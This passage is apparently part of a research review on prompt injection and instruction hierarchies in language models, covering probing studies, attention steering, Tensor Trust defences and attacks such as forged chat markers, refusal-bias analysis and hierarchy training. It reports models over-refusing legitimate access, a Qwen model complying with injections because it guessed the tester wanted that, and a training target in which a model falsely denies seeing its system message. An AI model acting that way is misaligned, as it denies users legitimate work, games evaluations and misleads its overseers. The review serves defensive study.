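Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, reached a similar conclusion about instructions and data. They gave models the same command in two settings, with the user asking the model either to carry it out or to summarize it. Probes distinguished the two settings with an AUROC of about 0.92 in both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when formatting cues such as quotation marks were misleading.

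Yu and colleagues then ran Qwen on requests that called for different tools, and copied activations from one request into another, but only the component along the direction that separates instructions from data. In layers 8 to 16 this never changed the model's choice of tool, but in layers 18 to 22 it changed 82% to 98% of choices. According to Yu and colleagues, the source's role can be read from the activations in earlier layers than those where intervening on it is useful.

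Their experiment is weaker evidence about roles than those figures suggest. Both requests were genuine user instructions, so a direction that represented only role should have had nearly the same value in each, and copying that value from one to the other should have changed little. By layer 18, the direction probably also carried information about which tool the model was about to name. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the two requests differed in more than role.

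### Where the user's words gain their influence

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) used 120,000 prompts and Llama-3.1-8B to compare conflicts between system and user with the social conflicts from *Control Illusion*, such as a CEO against an intern. Probes could predict the outcome of both kinds of conflict, and their accuracy had nearly levelled off by about layer 10. The directions for social conflicts resembled one another, but those for system–user conflicts were distinct, so this model may handle a message's role and a person's standing separately.

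Zeng also divided the score of the first word in each reply into contributions from the two conflicting instructions. One instruction raised the score and the other lowered it in 26% of system–user conflicts and 16% of conflicts between a majority and a minority. In those cases, the system's instruction raised the score only 11% of the time, while the majority's raised it 72% of the time. (Zeng labels the 11% and 72% as shares of all prompts, but 72% of prompts can't fit within the 16% that had opposing contributions.) On this measure, the model usually responded to the system instruction by moving away from it.

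Zeng tried to use the social direction to strengthen the system's influence, but this failed. Zeng took the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of conflict and added it to Llama's activations while the model answered a question about China's capital. The answers became shorter whether the system or the user had asked for brevity. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction-following regardless of role. However, a general push towards short answers would produce the same result, and adding a random direction also had some effect.

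Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, turned the method of dividing up scores into an intervention called V-Steer. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head $h$, V-Steer calculates how much the system's words, $\phi_{h,S}$, and the user's words, $\phi_{h,U}$, contribute to the first word of the reply. It selects the heads where

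$$\phi_{h,U} > \phi_{h,S} + \epsilon$$

and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. In those heads it multiplies the information from the system's instruction by 3.5 and the information from the user's conflicting instruction by 0.25. The model then writes its reply as usual.

In three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this raised compliance with the system message on the conflicts from *Control Illusion* from between 4% and 18% to between 70% and 92%, depending on the model and the prompt. Emphatic wording in the system message barely changed which attention heads favoured the user.

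These models can follow the system instruction if its text is strengthened enough. But V-Steer doesn't show that they represent the ranking, because the researchers choose which text to strengthen. They also used it to make models favour the intern over the CEO. The selected heads don't seem to be a dedicated mechanism for authority either, since adjusting every head worked about equally well on Llama-3.1-8B, although it made repetitive replies more common. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the selected heads form a stable circuit for ranking roles.

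Strengthening one message at the expense of another can also reduce a model's general performance. Applying V-Steer to whole messages lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6, presumably because the user's message contained the question. A milder setting lowered the score by only 1.9 points and still raised system compliance from 7% to 61%.

### Can a model misread a source and still show who will win?

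A role probe estimates whose text a token resembles, while an outcome probe predicts which instruction the model will follow. If a model treats a neighbour's email as the user's message, an outcome probe may well also predict from its activations that it will follow the email. The outcome probe's 0.97 accuracy on Llama therefore doesn't show that the model represented the system instruction as having priority, because the probe also predicted when the model would follow the user instead.

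Misreading the source explains some conflicts more naturally than others. In an ordinary conflict between system and user, the user's text does come from the user. Llama could identify both sources correctly and still treat the system message as a default that users may change. Misreading is a more natural explanation when an email sounds like a user's request, because its style and its tag point to different sources.

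A model could also both misread an injected command and detect the injection. Ye and colleagues probed the model's internal states at the tokens of the command, while Dong and colleagues probed them just before the agent responded. Gupta and Tembey applied both kinds of probe to the same attacks and found that both distinguished successful attacks from harmless prompts better than they distinguished failed attacks from harmless prompts. But they reported averages for each group, so their results don't show how often a single attack triggered both signals.

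The evidence for role confusion comes from a narrow range of models. Ye and colleagues probed four, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and ran the agent trials on just one. They argue that models resist familiar injections by memorising attacks instead of perceiving roles, but they can't use probes to test this on leading commercial models because outsiders can't read those models' activations.

A small behavioural test suggests that at least one such model does use the real role. In a forum post inspired by the role-confusion paper, the independent researcher Fisher describes putting an instruction into a tool result for Claude Opus 5, which ignored it in all six trials. When Fisher sent the same text as a user turn, the model complied in all six. A model that relied on style alone should have treated both cases the same way. But Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the tool result contained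 fake role markers, so appearance also affected its behaviour.

Six trials per condition with one harmless instruction can't establish a general rule. Fisher also found four serious bugs in the scoring and design of the wider 42-model test and corrected them by rescoring the saved replies.

Another of Fisher's results raises a problem for tests like this one. A large Qwen3.5 model identified the text as an injection in 62 of 86 trials but complied 39 times. Some of its reasoning concluded that the evaluation would reward compliance. In those cases, it identified the source correctly and disregarded the ranking of sources only because of its guess about what the tester wanted. Counting its replies would therefore reveal little about how it treats a real email.

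### Are forged tags and prose claims one tactic to the model?

Damianakis and Psounis classify forged tags as structural spoofing and prose claims as social engineering, but they would merge the two classes if models turned out to process both in one decision. The experiment with 212 templates is relevant to that question because it included both kinds of text.

Prose statements that the command came from the user raised its Userness score, and so did imitation user markers. Templates that named the user in either way made up 24% of all templates but all of the top 5% by Userness. If Userness reflects how the model identifies a source, such a statement changes where the command appears to come from, just as a forged tag does, whereas PIAtlas treats the statement as a reason to comply.

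That would justify moving one kind of claim, but not merging the two classes. "This message is from the user" is a claim about where a text came from, while "I run the translation service" is about the person who wrote it. An assistant could believe the neighbour's claim and still represent her words as an email. Urgency and flattery include no claim about a source. Zeng also found distinct directions for social conflicts and system–user conflicts, which is evidence against a full merger, although Zeng studied another model and didn't test forged tags.

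The case for even partly merging forged tags with prose statements about the source depends on one probe and one model, gpt-oss-20b. Two tactics can raise the same probe score but influence the reply through different mechanisms. Researchers could test for this by removing the Userness direction from the activations while leaving the text unchanged. If both tactics lost most of their effect, they would probably share a mechanism. If only forged tags did, the boundary in PIAtlas would match a real difference in how the model works.

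## How do developers word a prompt to protect it, and how much does that help?

Protective wording makes attacks less likely to succeed on some models, but how much it helps varies widely. A model can also look safer than it is because it rejects legitimate input along with the attacks.

### Five tactics from Tensor Trust

In Tensor Trust, a defence surrounds the attacker's text and must still let in anyone who enters the access code. Toyer and colleagues read a random sample of these defences and found them more grammatical and straightforward than the attacks. They described five recurring tactics, and the table shows how each could protect the assistant translating the neighbour's email into French. The last two columns are an interpretation of which cue each tactic relies on and which type of attack uses a similar device.

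| Tactic | In the translation assistant's prompt | Cue | Similar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | "Translate everything into French" | Content | Ask directly |
| Warning | A statement that an outsider wrote the text and that the model should not follow commands in it | Source, stated in prose | End ambiguity |
| Assigned role | A statement that the model is a translation program | Content | Sentient door |
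| Delimiters | Markers before and after the email | Source, shown by format | Imitated chat markers |
| Repetition or examples | The rule again after the email, or some sample translations | Order (repetition) or content (examples) | Few-shot |

Attackers can imitate much of what defenders write because both sides use similar devices. Chen and colleagues list the attacks that players most often reused after receiving them. One contained fake markers for the end of the user's input and had beaten 46% of the 71 accounts that received it. When Toyer and colleagues tested Claude models, they wrapped each attack in tags, as Anthropic recommended, but warned that an attacker could easily write the same tags.

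A rule that comes after the attacker's text is harder to imitate, because the attacker does not control what follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, moving the operator's policy from before the opposing line to after it raised the share of conflicts the policy won by 20 to 48 percentage points on Qwen 3 models and by 12 to 20 on gpt-oss. Even so, the late policy won most of its conflicts in only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 configurations. The experiment did not test a policy stated both before and after the opposing line, which could do better or worse.

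The five tactics show what defenders wrote, which may differ from what worked. Toyer and colleagues did not count the tactics or measure their separate effects. From 39,371 distinct defences, they removed near-duplicates and those with long access codes, then kept the 3,839 that accepted the correct code on at least two of three models. They call the sampled defences successful, but a defence could pass this filter and still fail against most attacks.

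Some players also listed the attacks they wanted to stop. One published defence forbids the model from putting the password into poems, chat logs or scripts in a long list of programming languages, or accepting any message that opens with certain runs of brackets. Such a list can cover only the attacks its writer has thought of.

### Stopping attackers without locking out the owner

Toyer and colleagues built two benchmarks to compare models, one from 775 hijacks and the other from 569 extraction attempts. Hijacking robustness is the percentage of hijacks that fail to make the model output "access granted". Defence validity is the percentage of correct codes that produce this output.

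| Model (2023) | Hijacking robustness | Defence validity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 66.1% | 19.1% |
| Claude 2.0 | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 50.1% | 45.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 49.4% | 27.2% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 41.1% | 63.7% |

Llama-2-7B has the second-best robustness in the table, but it protected accounts badly. It granted access in 34% of the hijacking attempts and only 19% of the trials with the correct code, so an attacker was more likely to get in than the owner. The same was true of the other two Llama 2 models.

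Toyer and colleagues read the replies to find out why. The smaller Llama models often refused to do anything, citing unfounded safety concerns, so they blocked both attacks and correct codes. One denied access to someone with the right code, in a reply that called it unethical to deny access over a password. Claude 2.0 tended to treat the correct code as an attack. Assigning a role could also backfire. When a defence told Claude Instant that it was a security system called Fortress-X, the model replied that it was in fact a chatbot named Claude.

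A model could resist one kind of attack better than another. Llama-2-70B stopped half of the hijacks but only 18% of the extraction attempts, partly because its long, helpful refusals revealed parts of the prompt.

These results compare models and provide little evidence about the effect of wording, because every defence in the benchmark had already failed against the attack it faced on at least two models.

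### Better judgement or more refusals?

A stricter prompt can stop more attacks either by making the model better at telling attacks from legitimate input or by making it more likely to refuse both. Signal detection theory, a method common in psychology, measures these two effects separately. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies it to how models refuse unsafe requests.

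Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $FA$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discriminability, $d'$, and the response criterion, $c$, are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(FA)\big].$$

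A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily.

Suppose a model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones, which gives it a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. After its developer adds a stern warning, it refuses 93% of unsafe requests and 31% of safe ones. Its $d'$ is still about 2, but its $c$ has fallen to about −0.5, so it refuses more requests of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart. Testing only unsafe requests would make the warning look helpful, because the added refusals of safe requests wouldn't be counted.

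Gupta and Tanwisuth found this kind of exchange in 13 models. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They wrote each family at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt named the priority, an explicit one added conditions for applying it, and the clearest also said what to do when in doubt.

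| Clarity of the system prompt | Discriminability ($d'$) | Criterion ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 |
| Explicit, with a fallback | 2.41 | 0.363 |

Clearer prompts made models more likely to refuse, but the small differences in $d'$ could be due to chance. A model with exactly these average values would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones under a vague prompt, compared with about 80% and 5.8% under the clearest prompt. A developer who worries more about unsafe answers than needless refusals may prefer the clearest prompt.

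The choice of priority had a similar effect, with all 13 models refusing more readily when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering. Discriminability varied less between prompt families, and the direction of the difference depended on the model. The choice of model affected discriminability far more than any feature of the prompt did.

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured refusals of unsafe requests, so their figures may not carry over to prompt injection. They could also afford only 28 to 30 requests for each of the three commercial models, compared with 850 for each open one. Two of their prompt families resemble defences against injection. One told the model to put system and developer instructions above those from users and tools, and the other told it not to follow instructions inside quoted text. Replies that appeared to respect the ranking of instructions rose from 1.3%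 under the other families to 9.1% under the first of these. Replies that appeared to treat outside text as data rose from 0.2% to 1.0% under the second. However, the language model that labelled the replies was given only the replies, so it could count one as respecting the ranking just because the reply claimed to.

We can apply the same formulas to the Tensor Trust results by counting a blocked hijack as a hit and the rejection of an owner's code as a false alarm. This gives GPT-4 a $d'$ of about 1.9, Claude 2.0 about 0.1 and Llama-2-7B about −0.5. Llama-2-7B's value is negative because it rejected owners more often than it blocked attackers.

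### Emphasis and authoritative wording

One of the simplest ways to strengthen a rule is to tell the model that it must always follow it. Geng and colleagues tested this by adding such a sentence to the system message in one version of their conflict trials. The table shows how often each model followed the system's constraint without and with the added sentence.

| Model | Short prompts | Longer, more realistic prompts |
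|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.0% → 63.8% | 35.8% → 40.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% → 49.4% | 41.8% → 43.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% → 32.6% | 41.0% → 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% → 31.7% | 17.8% → 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% → 10.8% | 10.8% → 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% → 11.8% | 8.9% → 8.7% |

Emphasis made models follow system instructions more often in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but only GPT-4o followed them more than half the time, and only with short prompts. Emphasis raised GPT-4o's rate by 17 percentage points with short prompts but only 5 with longer ones.

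Repetition had less consistent results. When the researchers repeated the task description in the system message, next to the constraint, GPT-4o's obedience on short prompts fell from 47.0% to 31.3%, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 42.7% to 54.2%. A defender, though, would usually repeat the constraint rather than the task.

The gains from emphasis are hard to interpret for two reasons. The trials had no control with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and *Measuring Pragmatic Influence* found that even meaningless filler before an instruction made models follow it more often. The trials also never included a user whose instruction should have taken priority, so a model could have scored higher either because it had learned to rank its sources or because it resisted every user more.

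Balp-Straffon and colleagues combined five styles of system instruction with five styles of user instruction. An authoritative system prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's system compliance rate by 27 percentage points but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Placing an instruction in the system message also made gpt-oss-20b give it more weight, whereas Llama-3.1-8B gave it less. Authoritative wording may therefore work mainly by strengthening a preference the model already has. The larger Llama model in the table above counts against that explanation, because emphasis more than doubled its obedience on short prompts even though it usually followed the user's instruction.

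The user's wording matters too. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study, both Llama models followed the system prompt in at most 2% of trials when the user's instruction was written like a jailbreak, however the system prompt was worded. Gemma 4 31B followed the system prompt at a high rate in all 25 combinations of wordings.

### Numbered priorities

A developer can also number each instruction and tell the model which number takes priority. *Position, Role or Label?* tested this with pairs of conflicting instructions, numbered from 1 to 6, and a system rule that the lower number takes priority.

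Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, models followed the one with the lower number between 51% and 99% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. The smallest Qwen models had the lowest rates, which were no better than chance. Reasoning first raised the rate at 9 of 12 Qwen sizes, by up to 26 percentage points, and took the largest Qwen 3.5 model from 76% to 95%.

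Counting the replies that followed neither instruction lowers the range to between 24% and 87%, and the smaller gpt-oss model drops from 92% to 48%. Reasoning also no longer helps one model, Qwen3-14B. With reasoning, it chose correctly more often when it chose at all, but it chose less often, so its overall rate fell by about 5 points. No model followed the rule reliably enough for the researchers to conclude that it could keep even two levels in order 95% of the time.

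Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the task much harder in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, ManyIH, has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of priority, marked by tags inside a single message. In the coding tasks, the model has to solve a programming problem while working out which of 12 style instructions to follow. For example, three of them might specify indenting with two spaces, four spaces and a tab, and the model should follow the one whose tag has the lowest number.

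The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. These scores understate how often the models follow the right instruction, because a model passes only if it satisfies every instruction that should take priority and its code works. A coding task has six such instructions on average. A model that got each one right 87% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all six in about 43% of tasks.

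Accuracy was 7 to 24 percentage points lower on coding tasks with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts than on coding tasks with six levels and no conflicts. The model had to satisfy the same number of winning instructions in both sets, but the harder tasks contained more instructions in total, so the extra levels may not be the only cause.

Reasoning had a large effect here as well. GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at the high setting. Two Claude models did worse with a little reasoning than with none, then recovered at higher settings. With reasoning turned off, they had worked through each conflict in the visible reply, but they stopped doing so at the low setting. Working through the conflict in writing seems to help, whether in the reasoning or the reply, though longer reasoning is not always better. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the coding tasks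 and typically used about 1,000 reasoning tokens, while the largest Qwen 3.5 model used about 7,000 and came ninth.

The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a scale on which the higher number takes priority, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about 8 points lower on the coding tasks. Changing the numbers slightly while keeping their order reversed the pass or fail result in at least 8% of tasks for five of six models. Some of those reversals could be ordinary variation between runs.

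Numbered tags have the same weakness as delimiters, because they are only text. ManyIH assumes that a trusted party assigns the numbers and that nobody tries to cheat. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could give a malicious instruction a high-priority label, and they did not test whether models would follow the false label.

### Rewriting a defence after a break-in

Chen and colleagues used Tensor Trust's log to follow what owners did after 12,531 break-ins. The owner came back within a week in 27% of cases, and 78% of those who returned put a changed defence into use within that week. Of the changes, 91% were rewrites of the instructions, 7% were switches to another model and 2% were changes to the access code alone.

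To estimate the effect, the researchers looked at later attacks from the same family, meaning near-copies of the text that had broken in. Attacks can lose their power for reasons unrelated to one player's defence, so they compared the target's results with those of other defenders over the same periods:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (O_{\text{after}} - O_{\text{before}})$$

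Across 203 break-ins with enough data, the family's success rate against the target ($T$) fell by 24.5 percentage points more than its success rate against other defenders ($O$), with a 95% interval of 13.3 to 36.2.

This is the best evidence that rewording a prompt can help, because the game's check would normally have rejected a new defence that blocked everyone, including its owner. But the changes were not randomly assigned, and the few players who switched models may account for part of the effect.

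The improvement was also narrow. The relative drop was 47.4 points for exact copies of the text that had broken in, and 16.5 points under a looser definition of a family that included less similar texts. The estimates draw on somewhat different break-ins, but the pattern suggests that players mainly blocked the attack they had just seen.

Schulhoff and colleagues concluded more harshly from HackAPrompt that prompt-based defences do not work. Toyer and colleagues were more cautious, writing that clever prompting is "not yet sufficient". These verdicts differ from the improvement in Tensor Trust largely because of how many tries an attacker gets. In the 218 cases where the same family of attacks was used on a target both before and after a change, its success rate fell from 54% to 24%. If each attempt succeeded independently at those rates, the change would more than halve the risk from a single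 attempt, but the chance of at least one break-in over ten attempts would fall only from over 99% to about 94%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from each reply, and HackAPrompt's entrants could also keep revising their prompts after each failure. Better wording therefore protects more against a single hostile email than against someone who can keep trying.

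## Does training on a hierarchy change how models weigh sources?

Training on conflicts between sources makes models follow the higher-ranked instruction more often, even in kinds of conflict that the training left out. It is less clear whether they do this by tracking who wrote each instruction. A model could get the same results by recognising text that looks like an attack, or by obeying whatever comes first in the context.

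### The 2024 method

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on generated conversations, each paired with the reply the model should give. They used one method to produce the reply when the lower-ranked text agreed with the higher-ranked text, and another when the two conflicted.

To create training examples in which instructions agree, the researchers had a language model write requests with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split each into separate instructions about the task, language and length. They placed these instructions at different levels of the hierarchy and trained a model to reply as it would if the whole request were in the system message, so it learned to combine compatible instructions from different sources.

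When instructions conflicted, the researchers trained the model to give the reply it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For closed tasks such as translation, they generated this reply by adding a system message that told a model to treat any instructions in the text as part of the text. They discarded cases where the injection still worked, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the rest without the extra message.

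The training target differed for other conflicts. If a user tried to turn the model into a different assistant, the target was a refusal. For web browsing, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections that confused the first, and kept the original answer as the target. For attempts to extract the system message, the model learned to act as if it could not see that message. In one target reply, a user asks about the first message of the chat, and the model falsely answers that this is the first message.

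The researchers left jailbreaks, password theft and injections through tools other than the browser out of the training data to test whether the training generalised. Resistance was up to 63% higher on the main tests than for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned only on ordinary tasks, and up to 34% higher on the kinds of attack left out of training. Describing the hierarchy in a system message, without training, worked much less well.

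Wallace and colleagues concluded that the model had internalised the hierarchy. But the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests in two tests, one of which consisted of permitted requests written to look like jailbreaks. One would expect this if the model had partly learned what attacks look like.

### Passing the test without tracking roles

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that this sort of training and testing puts attacks only in the lower-ranked role. A model that has learned to reject a certain kind of text will therefore score as well as one that has learned to disobey a certain source.

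To tell the two apart, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built with a method similar to Wallace and colleagues'. They gave it system messages that set limits, such as an instruction that a finance chatbot must decline to recommend investments, and user requests that broke those limits. They also added a sentence, in either the user message or the system message, telling the model to ignore its constraints. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. Afterwards it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so the source of the sentence made almost no difference.

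The test had only 50 samples, and a system message that cancels its own rules has no obviously correct reading. The fine-tuned model may also have become more likely to refuse in general. Even so, its near-perfect record against the user's version isn't evidence that it distinguished the user from the developer.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B without any attacks in the training data. They used about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read either as data or as a request. In one, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical", not an answer to the user's question. The researchers then tested the model on attacks from Tensor Trust and from Gandalf, another password game.

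The fine-tuned model resisted far more attacks, but it still did some tasks that users inserted, such as checking grammar. To find out why, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. A model that tracked roles should have changed its replies, but this one mostly did not. It had learned to carry out certain types of task wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely corrected this.

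The retrained model also relied on a second shortcut, treating the main instruction as privileged only if it stood near the very beginning of the context. In a simple password check, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when the researchers put general sentences about being an AI assistant before the instruction. The same sentences lowered accuracy much less when they came after it. To confirm that the cause was distance rather than the sentences' meaning, the researchers inserted blank tokens instead, and in another version changed only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place. Resistance weakened gradually in both cases.

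Their proposed fix uses the same numbers. If the last token of the system message is at position $k$, the first token of the user's message normally gets the number $k+1$. Wang and colleagues gave it

$$k + 1 + d$$

with $d$ set to 256 or 512, and left the order within each message alone. The model can learn to associate the jump with a change of source, and nothing a user types can close the gap. The table shows the share of attacks that Llama-3-8B resisted.

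| Attacks | Before fine-tuning | Harmless examples | Harmless examples, with position gap | Harmless and swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

On this evidence, the gap is a partial remedy. It nearly doubled resistance to extraction but hardly affected hijacking, and the swapped examples helped more against both. Wang and colleagues prefer the gap because each new batch of examples corrects only the shortcut it was written for. The gap also reduced the dependence on the start of the context that remained after training on the swapped examples. Their results show that models with 8 or 9 billion parameters can learn shortcuts when fine-tuned on a small training set. Companies train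 on far more varied data, which may leave fewer shortcuts for models to learn.

### Reinforcement learning on conflicts

Later researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, built a set of 7,192 pairs of system and user messages. The system message sets a constraint that a program can check, such as highlighting at least eight sections. In half of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's message to conflict with that constraint. The system message also includes an instruction to think about how the two messages relate before answering.

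The table gives scores on the conflicts in IHEval, the 2025 benchmark on which GPT-4o had scored 70%.

| Model | Reasoning | Reasoning, with the ranking stated in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

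The three Qwen3 models gained 17 to 23 points from training. The newer Qwen3.6 gained 20 points from a reminder in the prompt and only 1.5 more from training, so it could evidently already apply the ranking and mostly needed the reminder.

When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on instruction pairs that agreed, its score still rose from 46.5% to 54.0%, over two fifths of the full improvement. Some of what looks like prioritizing the system message therefore comes from more practice at satisfying constraints, not from learning to resolve conflicts.

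The training also carried over to Tensor Trust, where the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B fell from 49% to 33%, with no loss on legitimate requests. Phi-4-mini-reasoning handled 72% of legitimate requests correctly, up from 33%, but the success rate of attacks on it also rose, from about 40% to 58%, so it seems mainly to have become more compliant.

OpenAI applied a similar idea to a commercial model. Each task in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) has a higher-ranked instruction, a program that scores the reply, and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. During training, an attacking model fills the slot. It tests a message on the current version of the model being trained and revises it based on the result, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. The tasks themselves are easy, so that failures reflect the conflict between instructions rather than a lack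 of ability.

The researchers expected the model to learn shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password comes up, so they included harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. Without these requests, average robustness was slightly higher (95.7% versus 94.1%), but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some individual results are more informative than the average:

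| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust, developer against user | 76% | 91% |
| Tensor Trust, permitted requests not refused | 91% | 90% |
| Conversations, developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| Conversations, system against developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |

The model resisted more Tensor Trust attacks without refusing many more permitted requests, so it had not simply become stricter. But it got no better at handling conflicts between system and developer instructions, as it should have if it had learned to apply the whole ranking better. It may instead have learned to be more careful with instructions from users, who are the usual attackers.

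OpenAI's internal test measures whether an agent resists a fixed set of generated attacks meant to make it do harmful things, such as send malicious emails. CyberSecEval 2 covers both conflicts in the hierarchy and malicious instructions in tool output. A model that scores 100% on a fixed set may still fail against an attacker who adapts to its replies. Guo and colleagues paid people to keep revising their attacks, which worked much less often on the trained model than on the original but still sometimes succeeded. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the narrower question of whether models would keep secrets placed in their prompts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all eventually disclosed them to a program that learned from its failures.

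*SecOPD* (2026) traces part of the remaining weakness to training that scores each reply as a whole. In one example, two models trained this way answer a question about biodiversity correctly, then add a sentence to comply with the injection. SecOPD instead scores each token, encouraging those that fit the trusted task and suppressing those that appear only because of the injection. This resembles Wallace and colleagues' target for conflicting instructions, applied token by token. With SecOPD, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded about a tenth as often as it did against the best earlier defence.

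Most of these methods train models on two to four levels of authority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five and treats violations at the top as more serious than violations at the bottom.

### Marking the source of every token

All of this training leaves the model to work out sources from role tags, which appear only at the edges of each message. Another approach marks the role on every token. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is normally the same whoever wrote the token. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) describes an early alternative, Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), which adds a learned set of numbers for the token's role. Every token in the neighbour's email would then carry a role marker that she could neither write nor remove.

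Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data instead of adding to them. They take the numbers two at a time and turn each pair through 90 degrees:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (-y, x)$$

Instructions keep their usual embeddings. The researchers fine-tuned six models with this change on ordinary instructions, without attacks or safety training. To measure separation, they put an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the unrelated instruction when it is among the instructions but not when it is in the data. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of models with ordinary embeddings and special markers. ISE did not consistently improve scores.

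Attacks also succeeded less often on three of the four sets, though they remained a threat. The average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, from 45% to 36% on another, and by 8.6 points on Tensor Trust. It did not change on RuLES.

Zverev and colleagues showed that the embeddings marking text as trusted or as data affect whether a model follows it. They took 1,000 prompts with an instruction hidden in the data and gave its tokens the embeddings of trusted text. The model followed the instructions almost twice as often, even though the words were the same. This is stronger evidence about cause than the link between role-probe scores and obedience, because the researchers changed only how the model encoded the source.

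They also found that ISE's mark was perfectly readable in the first layer but faded later, to about the level of an ordinary model. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, address this by renewing the mark at every layer. If $x_{ij}$ is the model's representation of token $i$ at layer $j$, and $k_i$ is the token's level of privilege, the layer works with

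$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

where $S_j$ is a small table learned for that layer. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, attacks built by automated optimisation succeeded between 1.6 and 9.2 times less often than with earlier methods. The injected instruction always asked for the same short output, however, so the result may not hold for more varied requests.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further by reducing the attention from the model's reply to outside text. They report attack success rates near zero on four sets of indirect injections, including sets unlike the training data.

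*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes a theoretical case for such marks. It argues that position and ordinary markers can never guarantee that a model will separate instructions from data, because position does not identify the source and an attacker can copy a marker. A tag that users cannot write and that survives every layer could guarantee separation. But even a reliable tag identifies only where text came from. The model must still learn to use that information, and ASIDE's remaining failures show that it may not.

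How a model should treat a source also depends on the task. A design that prevents a model from ever following instructions in outside text would protect a translation model well but could hamper an assistant whose user wants it to carry out the steps in a document.

### Where reasoning models go wrong

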